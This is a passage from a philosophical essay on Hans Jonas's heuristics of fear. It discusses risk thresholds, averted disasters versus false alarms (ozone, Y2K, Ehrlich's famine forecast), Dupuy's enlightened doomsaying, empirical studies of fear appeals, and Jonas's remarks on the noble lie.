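A simple threshold fails in the asteroid case, because the push carries a 10 per cent risk, far above one in a million, yet is much safer than doing nothing. A threshold has to apply to the risk that an action adds compared with the alternatives, and to the total over many actions. Someone still has to choose the number, and Kent's strictest limit is more than 10¹⁶ times smaller than Compton's. Kent's limit also can't be checked. If three independent safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, there is a one in a billion chance that all three are, and getting from there to 10⁻²² requires guessing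 how likely a disaster would be if they all failed.

The duty to minimise works well for the asteroid but is too demanding everywhere else. A country that followed it would spend nothing on music or holidays as long as another telescope could make the Earth slightly safer. The duty could also require people to rush a dangerous technology if they thought it would protect them from something worse, which is very different from Jonas's advice to be careful at the beginning.

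The ban on risks taken for gain is the closest to Jonas, since he allows people to risk a great deal to avert the worst but not to reach something better. It seems the most defensible of the three, as long as people apply it only to known paths to extinction and compare risks when every option carries one. It harms those who would have benefited from the risk. It would have delayed the physicists at Brookhaven by some years while they answered Kent. People with fatal diseases that a dangerous technology might cure could die because of the ban, and someone who thinks that the death of everyone is only the sum of individual deaths will find those deaths impossible to justify.

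Much then depends on who decides whether a path is closed, and when. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help decide, and to agree on limits long before anyone built the machine. Dar and colleagues finished their paper in September 1999, with the first collisions at RHIC planned for that autumn.

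## The charge of alarmism

People who call a warning alarmist may mean that it is false, that it backfires because frightened people freeze or look away, or that it helps rulers manipulate the public. A warning can deserve one of these criticisms without the others. For example, a truthful shout of "Fire!" in a burning theatre may still cause a stampede. Jonas invites all three because he asks people to cultivate fear and give priority to forecasts of disaster.

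### Being wrong as a merit

Jonas answers the charge of falsehood by arguing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," so it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things didn't turn out so badly. Dinneen also quotes the next sentence, "To have been wrong may be their merit."

A forecast that proves false because people acted on it is a *self-defeating prophecy*. The Claremont Review of Books compares Jonas with his biblical namesake, the prophet Jonah, who made such a forecast. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall within forty days. The people believed him and repented, and God spared the city.

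Some arithmetic shows how much Jonas's reply establishes. Suppose people think there is a 30 per cent chance that a warning is sound, meaning that disaster will follow if nobody acts. They act, with measures that would prevent a real disaster nine times out of ten, and nothing happens. The chance that the warning was sound is now

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28.

Critics who say "nothing happened" have hardly any evidence against the warning if people took precautions. The same outcome would have refuted it if nobody had.

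But the alarmists can't use the quiet outcome as evidence that they saved everyone either, since it would also have followed if there had been no danger. A priest who sacrifices a goat every December to make the days grow longer will see them lengthen every year, but the sacrifice has no effect. Jonas says only that having been wrong *may* be a merit. This is true, but he gives no way to tell when it is, so anyone whose forecast has failed can use the same defence.

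Jonas's priority rule will produce many false alarms, so he needs a way to tell them from disasters that were averted. A government that follows the rule heeds well-founded warnings even when it thinks them improbable. If it acts on a hundred warnings that each have a 1 per cent chance of coming true, about ninety-nine of the disasters would not have happened even if it had done nothing. Each decision might still be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down. But the public will see a government that is nearly always wrong, and will want to know whether it has ever prevented anything.

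### Ozone, computers and famine

The warning about the ozone layer began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, which hardly break down near the ground, would drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there would release their chlorine, and each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Early estimates put the eventual loss of ozone at roughly 7 to 13 per cent if production continued, enough to cause many more skin cancers.

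The estimates then went up and down for a decade. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an ozone loss of only 2 to 4 per cent, and a sceptic could fairly have called the early warnings exaggerated. A year later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The chemists had been right about the cause, but they had underestimated the damage, and nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica.

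Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, by 1996. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s and has been falling since, and ozone has stopped declining. When factories in eastern China secretly resumed making one of the banned gases after 2012, scientists noticed that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The simulation can't be tested directly, but scientists have measured most of the steps it relies on, so we can say that the protocol is why ozone stopped declining.

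The year-2000 computer bug is a less clear case. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts' forecasts ranged from wrong invoices to the failure of banks and power grids. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent. Companies and governments spent years finding and rewriting old code, and the United States alone spent about $100 billion. Little went wrong apart from two failures. On 1 January 2000 a ground station that processed data from American spy satellites broke down for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield had also begun to miscalculate women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

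Well before 2000, the Y2K bug was making shop terminals reject credit cards that expired that year, and some test systems failed when engineers set them to the new date. But Italy, which started repairs late and spent little on them, had hardly more trouble than the United States. The Australian economist John Quiggin used comparisons like this to argue that most of the money was wasted and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Others reply that the late starters had less old custom-written software and bought programs that American firms had already repaired. The repairs probably saved large banks and agencies from serious disruption, but the predicted collapse probably would not have happened even without them.

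In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed several million people in that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, often during or after wars. But the world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food per person has increased.

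Better harvests are a large part of the reason, but they began too early for Ehrlich's warning to have helped bring them about. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had begun developing new wheat varieties in Mexico in the 1940s, and Indian farmers were already harvesting a record crop in the spring the book appeared. Older fears of famine had helped to pay for this research, so some alarm did good. But Ehrlich wanted fewer births more than better seed, and he wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs". He can't use Jonas's defence, because he had denied that anyone could prevent the famine he forecast.

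### How to recognise an averted disaster

These cases suggest four tests for a warning that did not come true:

1. The warning said what would happen if people did nothing, and by what steps.
2. People then acted on one of those steps, early enough and on a large enough scale.
3. Someone measured a change in that step.
4. Harm had begun to appear before people acted, or appeared where they didn't act.

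| Test | Ozone | Year-2000 bug | Famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of what inaction would cause | Yes | Yes | No, because Ehrlich said that no crash programme could help |
| Action on a step in the forecast | Production of the gases almost ended | Organisations repaired their code | Mostly began before the warning |
| Measured change | Chlorine peaked and then fell | Systems that had failed tests later passed them | Harvests rose |
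| Harm without action | Ozone fell by more than a third over Antarctica | Small failures, few of them in countries that did little | Far fewer deaths than forecast, even where farmers hardly used the new seed |
| Verdict | Averted disaster | Some disruption averted, but the predicted collapse was a false alarm | False alarm |

The second and third tests rule out the priest with the goat, because nobody can measure any effect of his sacrifice on the sun. They also encourage people who issue warnings to say beforehand what evidence would show that they were wrong.

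The last test is the strongest, but it is also the hardest to apply to the dangers Jonas has in mind. We can look at other countries to see what happens without computer repairs, but there is no second humanity in which to observe the effects of leaving a technology unbanned. Sometimes part of the harm appears early, as it did over Antarctica. But an engineered organism that caused no trouble until it had spread everywhere would give no such sign, and people who had banned it could never be sure that the ban had saved them, though they could still show that their forecast had been reasonable.

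Jonas's demand that a forecast be well founded comes close to the first test, but a well-founded forecast can still be false. In 1968 Ehrlich could point to two recent failed monsoons in India and a rapidly growing population, and each step from there to famine was consistent with what people knew. His mistake was to treat this possible outcome as the only one.

### What false alarms cost

Whether a false alarm is tolerable depends partly on how much people lose by taking the precaution. If a precaution causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 100, people can act on up to 99 false alarms for every real one without being worse off overall. Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolution of disease, calls this the smoke detector principle, because it is much worse for a smoke detector to miss a fire occasionally than to go off whenever someone burns toast.

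Sunstein argues in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010) that strong precaution rules out the steps it requires, partly because precautions can also injure people. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and the American government, fearing a pandemic like that of 1918, had more than 40 million people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and about 450 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The fear of overpopulation did far more damage. India's government sterilised about eight million people in one year of the 1975–77 state of emergency, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich had written that the United States should have supported a proposal to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children, though his book didn't cause the sterilisations.

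Even Jonas, for whom no amount of money could outweigh the loss of humanity, has reason to limit false alarms, because they make people less likely to heed the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings had proved false. They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12 and 29 per cent more people where that share was one standard deviation higher.

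If each false alarm about the end of humanity led a tenth of the remaining listeners to stop paying attention, only 12 per cent would still be listening after twenty, and the next warning might be true. So even someone who cared only about humanity's survival would have to limit the number of alarms. This gives Jonas a better reason than cost to restrict his rule to dangers to humanity as a whole and to insist on well-founded forecasts.

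### Dupuy and the disaster nobody believes in

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy develops Jonas's remark about failed prophecies into a much stranger theory, which he calls "enlightened doomsaying". He sets it out in *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), first published in French in 2002.

Dupuy thinks that governments mostly fail to act on warnings because they don't believe what they know, and that uncertainty is often just an excuse. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war between France and Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. He also cites an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a danger only to the extent that they think solutions exist. Once people have prevented a catastrophe, it seems impossible again and their efforts look pointless, which is why people later mock the alarmists whom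 Jonas defends.

Dupuy thinks people don't find disaster credible because of the way they think about time. They picture the future as a set of branches, with disaster as one among many, and assume they will end up on another. To make disaster credible, he wants them to think of the future as fixed and to look back on the present from a time after the disaster.

Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* illustrates this with Anders's retelling of the Noah story. Nobody listens to Noah's warnings, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a mourner may wear. When people ask him who has died, he says that they have, and when they ask when, he says "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help him build an ark so that his prediction "may become false."

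The carpenter's words raise a difficulty. If the flood is certain to drown everyone, the ark is useless, and if the ark can save them, Noah's announcement was untrue. Dupuy's *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020) contrasts this with the forecasts of Bison futé, the French traffic service. When it warns of long queues, some drivers change their plans and the queues turn out shorter. Nobody calls the service a false prophet, because it only says what would happen if drivers didn't change their plans.

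A service that wanted its forecast to come true would have to allow for the drivers' reaction. Suppose the queue would be 20 kilometres long without a forecast, and each kilometre announced persuades enough drivers to stay at home to shorten it by 0.6 kilometres. If the service announces a queue of *x* kilometres, the real queue will be 20 − 0.6*x* kilometres. The two are equal when *x* is 12.5, so a forecast of 12.5 kilometres comes true even though drivers react to it. Dupuy calls such a forecast a fixed point.

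When a disaster either happens or doesn't, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays true once it is announced. If a prophet announces disaster, people prevent it, and if he announces safety, they carry on and the disaster happens. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), Dupuy thinks that Jonah at first ran away from his task because he foresaw that he would become a false prophet in this way.

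Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". He argues that people should announce a disaster that they will then avoid, except for a tiny chance, ε, of failing. This chance keeps the disaster part of the future, so the disaster can go on frightening them. Dupuy has nuclear deterrence in mind. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded from the near misses of the Cold War that "We lucked out." Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have protected people by keeping them from becoming complacent.

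Dupuy insists that ε isn't an ordinary probability, but ordinary probability gives a similar result. Suppose the danger of a nuclear war is 50 per cent if everyone feels safe, and each percentage point of danger people believe in makes them careful enough to reduce the real danger by five points. Then the only forecast that is still correct when people believe it is about 8.3 per cent, because 50 − 5 × 8.33 ≈ 8.3. If people believed the danger was zero, it would return to 50 per cent. An accurate forecast can therefore keep people on their guard even if they don't think the future is fixed.

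### Objections to treating disaster as fated

Inference's *mad made world* states the obvious objection: "no one is much motivated to avoid the inevitable." Dupuy partly agrees, and criticises the French "collapsologists", who forecast the breakdown of industrial society, for paralysing people. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, has said that the collapse is certain around 2030 and that nobody can do more than marginally change its course. Dupuy quotes Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, and that those who are certain of peace also let war happen because they grow careless.

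Dupuy also complains that others attribute to him the view, which he calls absurd, that people are most likely to avoid a disaster if they believe it is certain. He holds that a disaster can be necessary without being certain, a distinction few people will be able to keep in mind when they read a forecast. Jonas's advice to treat a doubtful danger "as if certain" is easier to follow, since it applies only to the decision and lets people believe they can still avert the danger.

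Dupuy's method also needs widespread agreement. *Diabolical Diagramming* objects that people who profit from fossil fuels are unlikely to adopt a new idea of time that would cost them money, and that others may lose heart when they see this. It reports Benoît Pelopidas's worry that people might just wait and hope for luck. Dupuy admits that his theory is not a blueprint for political action.

The ozone case suggests that people can do without Dupuy's theory. Chemists said what would happen if production continued, and governments believed them without anyone having to regard the loss of the ozone layer as fated. But the case also gives Dupuy some support, because people found the disaster much easier to believe in once part of it had happened. Governments did not agree on the treaty until two years after scientists had found the hole.

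### Whether frightening people works

Jonas's view that feeling has to move the will is a psychological claim. Experimenters have tested something close to it for over seventy years by studying *fear appeals*, which are messages meant to change behaviour by arousing fear.

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school pupils lectures on dental hygiene that varied in how frightening they were. A week later, the net share of pupils who had taken up the recommended habits was 36 per cent after the mildest lecture and 8 per cent after the most frightening one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described how frightened people may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget or play down the danger.

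Later research has found more support for fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared people who had received a fear appeal with people who had received a less frightening message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that the average person who received the fear appeal did better than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people how to avoid the danger, and when it asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, instead of a lasting habit. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

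This is good evidence against the idea that fear generally paralyses people, but the effect is small, and intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study frightening pictures and text made no difference to how many people had a tetanus injection.

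Researchers still disagree about whether to use fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites an analysis of 93 studies, which found that messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the losses from failing to prevent it. That finding bears only indirectly on fear, since a message can mention a loss without frightening anyone.

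Most of these experiments concern dangers to the listeners themselves, such as smoking or disease. Jonas wants people to fear for others who will live long after them, so climate change is a better test. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants read about the effects of climate change in the gloomy style of many news reports. In another, participants wrote a letter about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable, addressed to a child who would read it as an adult.

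The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information, and tree planting. To plant trees, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain patterns, and each finished page paid for a real tree.

The frightening message increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. But people who had read it planted fewer trees than the control group, and no intervention increased planting. The letter increased policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent. Most of the effects were small, and they appeared mainly among people who already believed in climate change.

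These results support Jonas only in part. Fear got people to pass on the warning more than to do tedious work, so his claim that fear moves the will is at best partly true. Writing the letter comes closest to the exercise he recommends, because people have to think of a particular child and their own responsibility. It also raised support for public policy, which Jonas cared about more than private conduct. But it may arouse affection or pride as much as fear, so the result also fits Bae's proposal that compassion should come between fear and action.

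In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) tested the same interventions on a harder task. The 3,055 participants, from six countries, chose between resting and clicking boxes at 50 to 95 per cent of their top speed. The extra effort earned larger donations. In half of the rounds the money went to a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and in the other half to one that provides food. Only two interventions consistently increased effort for the climate. One made the effects of climate change seem closer, and the other presented climate action as patriotic and as protecting people's way of life.

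Neither the frightening message nor the letter was among them. But each intervention had only about 250 participants, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, and these people had already taken part in the larger project. The result still supports one part of Jonas's account, that people should make distant harm feel close, but it doesn't show that the closeness has to be frightening.

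A rival explanation of how fear works would fit these findings. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* reports the view of the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues that the evidence that emotions directly cause behaviour is "neither extensive nor convincing". They think emotions mainly give people feedback. A driver who has frightened himself by overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again, and later follows that rule without feeling afraid. Ferguson's driver, who recalls her near miss at the junction, behaves similarly. If this is right, a society needs fear while it is working out its rules, and much less afterwards.

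*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another tournament of climate interventions, found that showing people their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this method. Jonas therefore seems right that information alone often leaves people unmoved, but fear is only one of the things that can move them.

Abramovay (2016), in *A heurística do medo, muito além da precaução*, calls fear and guilt the worst enemies of mobilisation against global warming, because apocalyptic scenarios lead people to side with their own group and defend their way of life. He approves of environmental organisations that show how a low-carbon life could be better. He still defends the heuristics of fear, which he reads as an ethical guide for science and technology rather than a style of campaigning.

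On this reading, most of the experiments don't test Jonas's main idea, which is that people should frighten themselves to find out what they value. The sender of a fear appeal usually wants others to do something the sender has already chosen. A minister could picture a ruined coastline before deciding on a sea wall and then explain the decision to the public in terms of jobs and safe houses. But Jonas also wanted ordinary people to accept great sacrifices, which raises the question of what their leaders may tell them.

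### The noble lie

In the political chapters of his book, Jonas doubts that people in rich countries will willingly give up their comforts, and considers whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might do better. He also mentions the "noble lie", Plato's term for a false story that rulers tell for the good of the city. If the truth is too hard to bear, Jonas writes, "then the good lie must do service". A government might even mask fear with hope, promising a splendid future to win support for austerity. Critics have read this as an argument for authoritarian rule by ecologists. Marianna Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, finds the argument self-contradictory, because responsibility should arise from freedom.

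Dinneen replies that these passages are an exercise in the heuristics of fear. Jonas describes the tyranny and the lie so that readers will recoil from them and change their habits while they still have a choice. This fits Jonas's remark that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and his hope that "the grim truth can also inspire". Someone who seriously planned to deceive the public would also be unlikely to announce the plan in a book.

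The defence works better against the charge of tyranny than against the charge of lying, because if Jonas exaggerated his sympathy for tyranny to frighten his readers, he manipulated them a little himself. Dinneen comes close to accepting this when he suggests that, for a noble purpose, public discourse may blur the line between a worst case and the truth. Dupuy's prophet raises the same problem, because his method works best when the audience doesn't know that he has allowed for its reactions. Dupuy prefers a democratic version, in which a whole society knowingly agrees to treat a future as fixed. He cites France's post-war economic plans, for which planners consulted widely to find a picture of the future attractive and credible enough for people to make it come true.

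The noble lie would ruin Jonas's own method, which is a stronger reason for him to reject it than its critics usually mention. An invented case can show people what they value, as long as they know it is invented. If a government presents an invented danger as a well-founded forecast, people can no longer tell which dangers the priority rule covers. Officials who lied to the public would also find it hard to get the truth themselves, since scientists would learn which forecasts the government wanted. Jonas wants humanity to survive as a species that can take responsibility, but people whom a lie had frightened into saving the planet would not have taken responsibility for it.
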